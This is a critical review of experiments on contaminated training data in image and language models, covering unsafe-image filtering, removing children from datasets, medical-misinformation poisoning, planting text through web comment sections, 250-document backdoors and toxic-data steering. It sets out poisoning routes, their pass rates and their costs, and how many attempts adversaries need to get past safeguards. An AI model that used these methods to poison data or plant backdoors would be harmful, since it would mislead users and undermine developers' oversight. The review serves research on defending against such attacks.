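About 1 per cent of the pictures generated from harmless prompts were unsafe, whatever the training data. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that contamination is invisible to well-meaning users and that its effect is "exclusively adversarial". However, each model was tested on 1,000 harmless prompts and produced between 5 and 15 flagged pictures, which is too few to detect a change of half a percentage point. For a service that generates a million pictures a day, an increase of that size would mean 5,000 more unsafe pictures daily.

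The team took many of the hostile prompts from sites where people share prompts and image models, so they include requests that real users make, not just sophisticated attacks. But nine in ten prompts in the test were hostile, which is far from typical, and the overall rates depend on that proportion. With equal numbers of harmless and hostile prompts, the model trained on the original data would have scored about 12 per cent instead of 20.6.

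This weakens the paper's claim that the model amplifies contamination 17-fold, a figure based on 1.2 per cent of training images and 20.6 per cent of outputs being unsafe. The calculation also ignores that 16.6 per cent of the clean model's outputs were unsafe, so only the additional 4 percentage points can come from the flagged images.

Friedrich and colleagues also write that filtering lowers the unsafe rate under hostile prompts by about 10 percentage points, a relative reduction of 35 per cent. That comparison starts from a dataset in which they had used duplicates to raise the share of unsafe images to 5 per cent. Filtering the original dataset would have lowered the unsafe rate from 22.8 to 18.3 per cent, a reduction of 4.5 points, or about a fifth.

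A third claim is that uncurated web data is already contaminated enough to produce half the maximum effect. The researchers infer this from a formula fitted to their seven results, which puts the halfway point at 1.2 per cent contamination. But their original data was synthetic, so its contamination rate is weak evidence of the web's. The formula also has four adjustable parameters, and the experiment covered only four levels of contamination, so a close fit was almost guaranteed.

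The results by category are more useful to a developer than the total. The table gives the share of all 10,000 pictures that the main classifier assigned to each category.

| Category | Clean data | Original data (1.2 per cent) | Enriched data (9.6 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Sexual content | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Violence | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Weapons and drugs | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
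| Animal cruelty | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Disasters | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Hate | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Self-harm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Criminal planning | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Cleaning the original data reduced nudity in the model's output by two-fifths and other sexual content by a quarter. Violence fell by less than a tenth, which could be due to chance. The number of images a filter removes also poorly predicts its effect. More than a third of the flagged images showed weapons or drugs, but removing them lowered that category's output by only 0.8 points, less than half the drop in nudity.

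Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what nudity or a wound looks like, whereas hate and humiliation depend more on context, which the text encoder may supply. That is plausible, but the self-harm result has a simpler explanation. Only about 0.2 per cent of the flagged images, or roughly 200, were classed as self-harm, so there was almost nothing for the filter to remove. The researchers repeated each of these images well over a hundred times in the enriched datasets, which tests the effect of repetition more than of variety. The experiment is therefore good evidence that filtering works against nudity, but it doesn't show whether filtering would work against self-harm images in a dataset that contained many of them.

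### Why a clean dataset still produced unsafe pictures

The model whose training data contained no flagged images still produced unsafe outputs 16.6 per cent of the time, possibly because the classifier had missed some unsafe training images. To check, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model on only the 6.69 million images that all four classifiers labelled safe, and 13.6 per cent of its outputs were unsafe. Part of that improvement may be due to other differences between the datasets. When the researchers compared models trained on two sets of 769,000 images, the stricter filter lowered the rate by only 1.5 percentage points, from 15.3 to 13.8 per cent.

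The synthetic training images were another possible cause, so the team trained a model on 1.49 million real web photographs from the MONET collection, filtered with the main classifier. Of the pictures it produced, 23.1 per cent were unsafe, a higher share than from the model trained on the unfiltered original synthetic data. In this experiment, the source of the training images affected safety more than filtering did.

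Friedrich and colleagues estimated the effect of filtering entirely from AI-generated images, because they did not train a comparison model on unfiltered photographs. Most of the concern about training data is about photographs from the web, and filtering those might have a larger or smaller effect.

Some of the remaining risk comes from the text encoder, which the researchers used without retraining. They repeated the experiment after replacing it with either the encoder from CLIP or the one from SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP altered to weaken unsafe concepts.

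| Text encoder | Unsafe outputs, original data, per cent | Unsafe outputs, clean data, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 20.6 | 16.6 |
| CLIP | 18.5 | 14.7 |
| SafeCLIP | 13.0 | 9.6 |

SafeCLIP with clean data gave the lowest rate, 9.6 per cent. Friedrich and colleagues describe this as a 42 per cent improvement on the original encoder, but some of that comes from switching to CLIP's design. Compared with ordinary CLIP, SafeCLIP lowered the rate on clean data by about a third. For a model using CLIP and the original data, switching to SafeCLIP lowered the rate by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for cleaning the data. Doing both would give most of the benefit of each. SafeCLIP's pictures scored about as well for quality as CLIP's.

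The encoder does not explain everything, since nearly one picture in ten was still unsafe. The researchers also removed a single pattern in the original encoder's numbers that marked unsafe requests, but this made no difference. They suspect that the part of the model that draws the picture can build unsafe scenes from safe components. Tripling the model's size barely changed the rates on either dataset.

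### Harmless fine-tuning

Friedrich and colleagues also imitated developers' usual fine-tuning, using about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labelled safe. The clean model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent, higher than the original model's rate before fine-tuning.

The original model's rate also rose, but only to 26.6 per cent, so the advantage of filtering the original data shrank from 4 points to 1.3. Friedrich and colleagues stress a milder result, in which the gap narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 points, because they compare the clean dataset with the one they had enriched to 9.6 per cent. SafeCLIP kept more of its advantage. In a shorter test, fine-tuning doubled the clean SafeCLIP model's unsafe rate to 18.6 per cent, but the clean model with the original encoder reached 24.5 per cent.

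Fine-tuning on safe pictures made the model less safe. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that this is because the fine-tuned model draws better, and a classifier recognises a well-drawn knife wound more readily than a smudge. They see the same pattern in 17 released models, where newer ones tend to score worse on safety. If they are right, fine-tuning did not teach the model anything harmful, but some of its earlier safety came from lack of skill. A developer who filters the data and then improves the model has to measure its safety again.

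### Learning a combination without examples

Friedrich and colleagues infer concept composition by ruling out other explanations. Kale and colleagues tested it directly with pictures from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. Each dataset had 4,000 pictures of people with one hair colour and no glasses, plus 64 to 4,000 pictures of people with glasses and a different hair colour.

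With 750 pictures of glasses in the training data, about 0.1 per cent of the generated faces were blonde people in glasses, and with 1,000 the share rose to 1.5 per cent. Such a sharp threshold suggests that even imperfect filters might help, because removing most examples of a concept might leave too few for the model to combine it with anything else.

A second test, with black hair, was less encouraging. This time the researchers steered the model towards the combination instead of counting how often it appeared unprompted. With 250 pictures of glasses, the model produced the combination 27 per cent of the time, and with only 64 it did so 9 per cent of the time. A filter that reduced 4,000 pictures to 64 would have removed 98.4 per cent of them. These were small models that drew only faces, so the thresholds will be different for a commercial generator. But the comparison suggests that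 testing with ordinary requests can greatly underestimate what a determined user could obtain.

### Removing children from the training data

Because image models can combine concepts they learned separately, a developer who wants to prevent CSAM by filtering has to remove either pictures of children or adult sexual content, in addition to known abuse images. Stability AI chose to remove sexual images. Child-safety organisations have recommended keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow such recommendations. Creţu and colleagues tested filtering out pictures of children, and considered "child" easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

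Creţu and colleagues' first finding is that existing software cannot detect every image of a child. They tested more than 20 methods, including age estimators, models that answer questions about a picture, and searches for words in its caption. The best method, which combined pictures and captions, detected 93.9 per cent of the images of children in one sample, but also wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the images without children. They estimate that a filter this good would still leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions.

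The researchers applied the filter to two collections, one of 2.3 million images and one of 34.3 million. It removed more than a quarter of each, but left roughly 10,000 pictures of children in the smaller collection and 519,000 in the larger. They then trained image generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions.

The researchers used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for CSAM. Like the CelebA test, this measures whether a model can combine two concepts, but here the filter was supposed to remove one of them. Human raters judged whether each picture showed what the researchers had asked for.

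Creţu and colleagues define a safe model using a "security game" between a developer and an adversary. The adversary may first alter the model, if the way it was released allows this, and then chooses a prompt. The adversary wins if the generated picture has the properties they wanted. The adversary can try again after failing, so the developer needs to know how many attempts a win usually takes, not just whether one is possible.

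If each attempt succeeds independently with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. If r is 0.2, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.107 after ten attempts and 0.086 after eleven, so an adversary needs eleven attempts for a better than 90 per cent chance of success. Halving r to 0.1 raises that number only to 22. To raise it to 1,000, the developer would have to reduce r to about 0.0023, or one success in more than 400 attempts.

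Modest reductions in a model's unsafe rate are therefore weak protection against someone who keeps trying. A user who picked prompts at random from the hostile ones in the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues would need 12 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of an unsafe picture with the model trained on the original data, and 15 with the clean model. Repeating a single prompt is less reliable, because some prompts hardly ever work. When Friedrich and colleagues used the clean model to generate 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts, 57 per cent of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture.

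In the study by Creţu and colleagues, filtering made the combination only slightly harder to obtain. With hand-written prompts, an adversary needed 12 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success on the smaller dataset and 9 on the larger. Software that automatically improved the prompts reduced these numbers to 9 and 7. Filtering gave less protection on the larger dataset even though it removed a similar share of the data, probably because more pictures of children remained. It may therefore give even less protection on datasets of billions of images.

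The filter had a clearer effect on apparent age. Raters judged the children to be about 7.5 years old on average in images from the unfiltered models and 15 or slightly older in images from the filtered ones. The figure of 12 attempts counts any apparent minor as a success, so it understates how much the filter hindered generating images of younger children, though a sexual image of a 15-year-old is also CSAM.

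Most of this protection disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children. On the smaller collection, the adversary needed one more attempt than with the unfiltered model, and on the larger collection, the adversary needed no extra attempts. The apparent age also fell, to about 11 and 10 years. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to depict particular child actors, they found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models, though that test had only five raters.

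A better detector would not solve this problem for open-weight models, because anyone who can alter a model can add a concept that its training data never contained. To imitate perfect filtering, Creţu and colleagues tested an existing version of Stable Diffusion on a Pokémon character introduced after the model was trained. No prompt produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of the character, it generated the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

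The prompts failed before fine-tuning, which is more encouraging and agrees with what Nichol and colleagues found when they removed people from GLIDE's data. A filter that removes every example may protect a closed model whose provider does not let users fine-tune it. The provider can also add other defences, such as monitoring. Twelve attempts are few for an offender with a private copy of the model, but on a monitored service each attempt gives the provider a chance to notice and block the account. Creţu and colleagues point out that offenders can spread their attempts over several accounts. They also tested filtering alone, so their results don't show how well it works with such checks.

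Glasses are also an imperfect stand-in. They leave the face visible, and most of the generated pictures showed clothed children or no body at all, so a model's ability to produce CSAM could be greater or smaller than these tests suggest. The results support only the narrower conclusion that incomplete filtering did not prevent the models from combining a child with something else.

### Side effects on harmless requests

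Removing pictures of children also removes the adults and places shown in them. The filtered model trained on the larger collection was worse at drawing playgrounds. That collection contained only pictures with a human face, and playground pictures with a face usually show a child. The smaller collection also had many pictures without people, and filtering it did not significantly affect how well the model drew playgrounds.

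For the prompt "mother", raters judged the women in both filtered models' pictures to be older. The filtered model trained on the larger collection also produced pictures of a "mother" and a "woman" that looked more like paintings and less like photographs. Filtering did not make it harder to get a picture of a mother, and sometimes made it easier, perhaps because the remaining training pictures showed fewer children beside mothers.

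Creţu and colleagues tried filters with fewer false alarms to see whether removing harmless pictures by mistake had caused the side effects. The side effects changed but did not disappear. On the larger collection, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked more like paintings, but on the smaller one, the new filter led to fewer recognisable playgrounds and more painting-like mothers.

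A standard measure of overall image quality showed little of this, with no significant change in most comparisons. Friedrich and colleagues used the same kind of overall scores when they reported that filtering did not measurably reduce quality. Their scores are good evidence that the pictures did not generally become blurrier or match their captions less well, but they could easily miss a change in who appears when a user asks for a nurse or a family on a beach.

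## Training experiments: false and toxic text in language models

A language model trained on bad text can learn false claims, such as an invented side effect of a vaccine, or dangerous facts. It can also learn a tendency to write abusively or comply with harmful requests. A model can learn either the bad information or the bad tendency without the other. For example, a polite chatbot may still give users the wrong dose of a medicine. Data filtering also seems to affect the two differently. Removing text can keep a model from learning specialised facts, but it has sometimes made bad tendencies harder to correct.

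### Medical falsehoods at 0.001 per cent of the data

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that models trained on it behave as the planter wants. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested it with false medical claims. They generated articles that contradicted accepted medicine, mixed them into The Pile, a public collection of training text, and trained models from scratch on the result. In six models of 1.3 billion parameters, 0.5 or 1 per cent of the training tokens (words or parts of words) came from the false articles. A seventh model was trained without them.

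According to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, The Pile mentions each of the study's 60 topics more than 200,000 times on average, so replacing even half a per cent takes a lot of text. The team therefore looked for a much smaller amount that still did harm. When false claims about vaccines made up 0.01 per cent of the training tokens, more than 10 per cent of the answers contained wrong information. At 0.001 per cent, more than 7 per cent of the answers were harmful.

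Some of those answers would probably have been wrong without any poisoning, so the shares overstate the effect of the planted articles. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* cites the paper's separate finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (again 0.001 per cent) with 2,000 articles led to a 4.8 per cent increase in harmful content. This figure is an increase, while the 7 per cent is a share of all answers, so the two are not directly comparable.

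To judge harm, the researchers read hundreds of passages from the clean and poisoned models. Most prompts were plain sentence openings for the models to continue, such as the name of a medical concept followed by "risks" or "treatment". Many were phrases that a worried patient might type, so an innocent user could have run into the false claims. A later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, nevertheless calls these prompts adversarial.

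The most popular open-source benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the study. The medical benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, many from licensing and entrance exams. One of them, MedMCQA, covers more than 2,000 healthcare topics, so few of its questions are likely to concern the poisoned ones. Choosing an answer from a list is also easier than writing a paragraph, and a model that makes up a vaccine risk when writing may still choose the correct answer on a test. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) reports the same problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored about as well on medical benchmarks after fine-tuning on poisoned data. Alber and colleagues propose checking answers against a graph of known medical relationships instead.

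They also estimate that 40,000 articles, costing under $100 to generate, would make up the same share of the training data of LLaMA 2, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. This assumes that the share of false text determines the harm at any model size, and that every article reaches the training set.

### From a web page into the training set

Alber and colleagues put the false articles into the training data themselves. Someone who plants text on the web has less control, because a crawler has to copy the page, the text extractor has to keep the planted passage, and the developer's filters have to accept the page. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how likely text planted in public comment sections is to pass these steps. They replaced the comments in stored copies of pages and posted nothing on live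 websites.

Of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive, 3.4 per cent had comments. The text extractor kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments. The filters behind Olmo 3 then accepted only 5.5 per cent of the pages that carried them: 28.8 per cent passed the rules on length, repetition and the like, 40.4 per cent of those passed the English-language filters, and 47.1 per cent of the remainder passed the quality filter. The chance that a planted comment reaches the training set from a randomly chosen page is therefore

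0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13 per cent, roughly one page in 740. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent, but the measured stages multiply to 0.13.) Wikipedia, the target in earlier research on poisoning, supplies 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used for Olmo 3. By this count, comment sections offer about twice as many documents to tamper with.

The comparison with Wikipedia is rough. Planted text would reach 0.13 per cent of pages only if someone posted successfully on every page with comments, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that many sites may have defences that a stored copy doesn't reveal. The planted comments also averaged 37.5 words, so if a typical page has 750 words, they would make up less than 0.01 per cent of the crawled text. On the other hand, 0.13 per cent is a share of all crawled pages, while Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent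 is a share of the documents left after filtering. Because filters discard most pages, the planted comments would appear in a larger share of the finished collection.

Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated commands but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims, since a faithful paraphrase of a false claim repeats it. Online advertisements were a poor way to plant text in training data because their content does not appear in the plain text that crawlers collect.

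### How much of a planted preference survives

Graf and colleagues then trained models on web text with planted passages that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often a model gave a sentence a higher probability when it praised the promoted company than when it praised the rival. A model with no preference would score 50 per cent, and the clean models scored between 52 and 55. The table shows the increase over a clean model of the same size, by the share of training tokens that were planted.

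| Parameters | 0.001 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 0.1 per cent, after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the lowest dose, the effect grew with model size. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same share, larger models trained on more planted tokens. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01 per cent and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001 per cent each trained on between 260,000 and 285,000 planted tokens, and their preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points. This suggests that the number of planted tokens matters more than their share, the opposite of what Friedrich and colleagues found for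 unsafe images, though the difference in model size may have affected the result.

Instruction training fine-tunes a model on example conversations to teach it to answer requests. The examples Graf and colleagues used contained no planted text, yet training on them removed most of the effect. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept around a fifth at the lower doses, which left it 2 to 3 points above the clean model at every dose. With only 20 test questions for each pair of names, such differences are hard to distinguish from noise.

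The models that Alber and colleagues tested only continued text, so their results may overstate the harm from a finished chatbot. The two experiments also measured different things. A slight preference for sentences that praise Citroën is much weaker than a recommendation to buy one, and an opinion about cars may fade more easily than a specific false claim about a vaccine.

### Backdoors and the 250-document result

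A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that made models write gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest training set, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the tokens.

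In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

A model that has learned a false claim may repeat it to anyone who asks about the subject. A backdoored model behaves normally until someone supplies the trigger, so routine tests can miss the fault and most users will never encounter it. A backdoor is probably also easier to plant, because no other pages contradict what the model learns about an invented phrase, whereas a false claim about vaccines has to compete with many accurate pages. The experiment therefore does not show that 250 web pages could teach a model such a claim.

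Graf and colleagues use the 250-document figure to estimate the effort of an attack through comment sections. At a success rate of 0.13 per cent, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. But the poisoned documents in the backdoor experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has perhaps 50, so it may take many more than 250 comments to have the same effect.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German. According to their summary of *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025), backdoors that made models produce gibberish seemed to survive instruction and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but the study's larger models had trained on unusually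 little text for their size.

### Toxic text that made a model easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately trained models on abusive text. They gave every model the same amount of text from C4, a filtered web collection, and varied how much they added from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan posts made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent of the training data. The team trained two models at each percentage, each with about a billion parameters.

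The researchers then steered the models during text generation. A language model contains many attention heads, small components that pass information between words. For each head, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish toxic from harmless text using the head's internal numbers. They chose 30 heads and shifted their numbers away from toxicity at each step of generation, using a weak, medium or strong shift.

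The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10 per cent 4chan text. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of text openings for the models to continue. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of their continuations from 0 to 100. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so a higher loss means steering did more damage.

| Correction | ToxiGen: clean / 10 per cent | RealToxicityPrompts: clean / 10 per cent | Loss: clean / 10 per cent |
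|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

The 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic, but steering made the same model less toxic than the clean one. This advantage increased with the dose of 4chan text, up to 10 per cent. At higher doses, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues warn that the best dose may differ for other models. They included 25 per cent only to make sure they found the turning point.

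Their explanation is that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in much the same way as unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity also damages other abilities. More toxic examples help the model separate these concepts. They support this with the finding that their classifiers recognised toxic text slightly more accurately in the model trained on 25 per cent 4chan text than in the clean one.

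Comparing the models at the same steering strength overstates the benefit of toxic training data, because steering did more damage to the model trained on it. Medium steering of that model and strong steering of the clean one led to nearly the same loss, 2.85 and 2.88. At these settings, the toxic-data model scored far better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

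The effect extended beyond steering. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and the 10 per cent model scored 27.5. Ordinary fine-tuning narrowed the difference to less than 2 points. In a test with 200 hostile prompts, strong steering reduced the prompts' success rate to 46 per cent for the clean model and 38.5 per cent for the 10 per cent model. This gap of 15 prompts could be due to chance.

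The advantage also depends on who controls the model. A provider can keep the steering on, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it out and use the more toxic model underneath. The doses of toxic text were also extreme. In the Microsoft audit, only about 4 per cent of crawled pages were toxic even before filtering, and most of those are unlike 4chan.

### Does filtering remove knowledge but not tendencies?

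In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues found a similar problem with compliance. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. After all the models had received instruction and safety training, they complied with almost no harmful requests. But fine-tuning for harmless purposes often weakens refusals, so the team also fine-tuned the models on maths problems and tested them again.

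| Text used in the first training stage | Harmful requests that succeeded, per cent |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| With rewritten versions of harmful text added | 33.6 |
| With examples of refusals also added | 25.1 |
| With moral education also added | 20.0 |

Filtering alone slightly increased compliance with harmful requests, while adding suitable text roughly halved it. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe text cannot learn how to respond to it. The rewritten text kept information from harmful pages but explained the harm. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes a related approach, in which a model rewrote 4chan posts and greatly reduced their toxicity scores. Exposure to harmful text may not fully explain these results. Maini and colleagues also warn that training only on the safest text can leave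 a model with less factual knowledge, which could affect its behaviour in other ways.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got much better results from filtering out specialised knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text on biology that could help someone build a weapon. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they had to judge each possible answer separately, and their unrelated abilities did not measurably suffer. They also substantially resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. But they could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering offers little protection if a model can search the web.

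O'Brien and colleagues speculate that these findings differ because filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies that a model can show without specific knowledge. Their own tests of the *Safety Pretraining* models support this explanation, since filtering did not consistently make those models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. But the experiments also differed in model size, filters and tests, and none used both kinds of filtering on the same model. Li and colleagues' results also call for a narrower version of the explanation, because leaving out toxic text did make the uncorrected model less toxic, though it seems to have made later correction less effective.

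False claims do not fit neatly into either category. A hoax found on a handful of pages is precise knowledge, and removing those pages might well work. A popular myth appears on thousands of pages, including articles that refute it, and existing classifiers are poor at distinguishing pages that repeat the myth from pages that refute it. A model may also need to know the myth to correct it. The success of filtering in biology is therefore weak evidence that it would prevent misinformation.

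O'Brien and colleagues also tried to suppress the biological knowledge by adding false text to the training data, which a language model produced by rewriting a separate set of biology papers to make them incorrect. This worked no better than filtering, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false text often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the separately written documents did not teach a coherent set of false beliefs, and that their biological vocabulary helped the models exploit clues in the tests. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A model can therefore learn to repeat planted falsehoods, as in the medical experiment, without losing its ability to identify the truth.

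### Results from 2026 and the limits of small models

Several papers from 2026 test parts of this explanation, though none repeats the 4chan experiment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI improved models' behaviour more than filtering out discussions of misbehaving AI. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), adding safety-related text in the last part of the first training stage made refusals more durable. On one set of harmful requests, a measure of how much later training eroded refusals was 51.2 with ordinary web text and 35.7 with safety-related text. Both results are consistent with the finding in *Safety Pretraining* that adding suitable text can improve models' tendencies, though only *Alignment Pretraining* compared this with removing bad examples.

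*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also treats filtering against dangerous abilities and filtering against misaligned behaviour as separate problems, and addresses the first.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used a model to predict which fine-tuning examples would cause misbehaviour, then removed them. On a multiple-choice test, fine-tuning on the filtered data added less misbehaviour than fine-tuning on the unfiltered data in all four models tested, although filtering with an ordinary classifier worked equally well for one of them. Removing bad examples from fine-tuning data can therefore improve a model's tendencies, even if removing them from the much larger web collection does not.

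Developers can combine these methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual and other explicit content out of the web data, training a separate version of the model for safety, and using that version to teach the final one. For later models, the developers plan filters for individual harms.

The largest model that any of these teams trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than a leading commercial model has. Souly and colleagues found much the same backdoor threshold in models that differed more than twentyfold in size, so it may well hold somewhat beyond 13 billion parameters. The 10 per cent optimum for 4chan text comes from one small model design and the 5-point increase in compliance after filtering comes from another, so neither figure is a safe basis for choosing the training data of a much larger model.

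How well planted behaviour survives later training is harder to predict. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, larger models lost more of their planted preferences during instruction training. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, though those backdoors came from fine-tuning. The loss of a planted opinion in a small model is therefore weak evidence about whether later training would remove a backdoor from a large one.

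## Tests of released models with ordinary and hostile prompts

Few outsiders can retrain a commercial model on different data, but anyone with access to it can send it prompts and examine the results. A systematic test needs a set of prompts, a rule for how many outputs to collect from each, and a person or program to judge which outputs are harmful. Testers usually report how often the model refuses and how often it produces something harmful. These rates need not add up to 100 per cent, because a model may accept a harmful request but produce a harmless or unrecognisable image.

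### Prompts, counting rules and judges

The choice of prompts alone can more than double the share of risky pictures an image generator produces. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, compared six collections of risky prompts. One collection produced risky pictures 32 per cent of the time, and their own did so 74 per cent of the time. They had reworded their prompts to make the risky request clearer, tried them on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and discarded those that failed to produce the intended content. Of the eight open-weight models they then tested, including those two, Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest average success rate, at 92 per cent, but the selection had already favoured prompts that worked on it.

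*T2I-RiskyPrompt* counts a prompt as successful if either of two pictures is risky, which can make a model's score higher than its rate of risky pictures. A model that produces a risky picture half the time would score 75 per cent if the two attempts were independent.

Safety classifiers can differ even more. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, prompted 11 current image generators for pictures that are harmful because of how they can be used, such as forged records, or diagrams that make a dangerous procedure easier to follow. They then ran five safety classifiers on 500 of the resulting pictures that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful. The best classifier caught 44 per cent and the worst 1.6 per cent. Another caught 15 per cent when given only the pictures and 43 per cent when also given the prompts.

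LlavaGuard, which performed worst, was the main safety classifier in the training experiments by Friedrich and colleagues. Its policy covers nudity, violence and similar content, so the result does not discredit its classifications of such content. But an unsafe rate based on LlavaGuard will leave out nearly all forged documents.

The 11 generators refused only 2.45 per cent of the requests on average. Refusal rates also depend on how bluntly the testers ask. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, avoided very explicit scenarios because simple filters often refuse them. With their prompts, the share of harmful pictures was 26 per cent for GPT-5, 44 per cent for Gemini 2.5 and 43 to 73 per cent for open models. The combined ratings of their three machine judges correlated closely with human ratings (0.96), though two of the judges belonged to the same model families as GPT-5 and Gemini.

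### Why newer image models score worse

Friedrich and colleagues gave their mostly hostile prompts to 17 open-weight image models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year. The trend had exceptions, and the rank correlation between release date and unsafe rate was 0.58, where 1 would mean that every newer model had a higher unsafe rate than every older one. The rate of nudity stayed flat, while the rates of hate and self-harm images rose most steeply.

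The rise could be due to weaker safeguards or to the models' greater skill. Friedrich and colleagues also suggest greater skill as the reason harmless fine-tuning made their models less safe. The results in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* also suggest that skill matters. Prompts about drug crime succeeded 74 per cent of the time with the old Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 99 per cent with HiDream, the most capable model tested. For explicit pornography, however, the rate was 98 per cent with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 78 per cent with HiDream.

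A more capable model should also be better at drawing nudity, so the lower rate suggests that some developers acted specifically against pornography. Friedrich and colleagues likewise suspect that developers filter sexual material and leave other categories largely alone. If safeguards remained aimed mainly at sexual material while models improved, that would explain the whole pattern, including the flat rate of nudity, even if no safeguard became weaker. Confirming this would require developers to disclose more about their training data and safety measures.

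The skill of closed models also affects how harmful their output is. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused 5.4 per cent of requests, more than any other generator, yet 95 per cent of the pictures it produced scored above 4 out of 5 for how well they achieved the request's harmful purpose. Wan 2.7 Image refused only 0.45 per cent of requests, but it followed prompts less accurately, and just 17 per cent of its pictures scored above 4.

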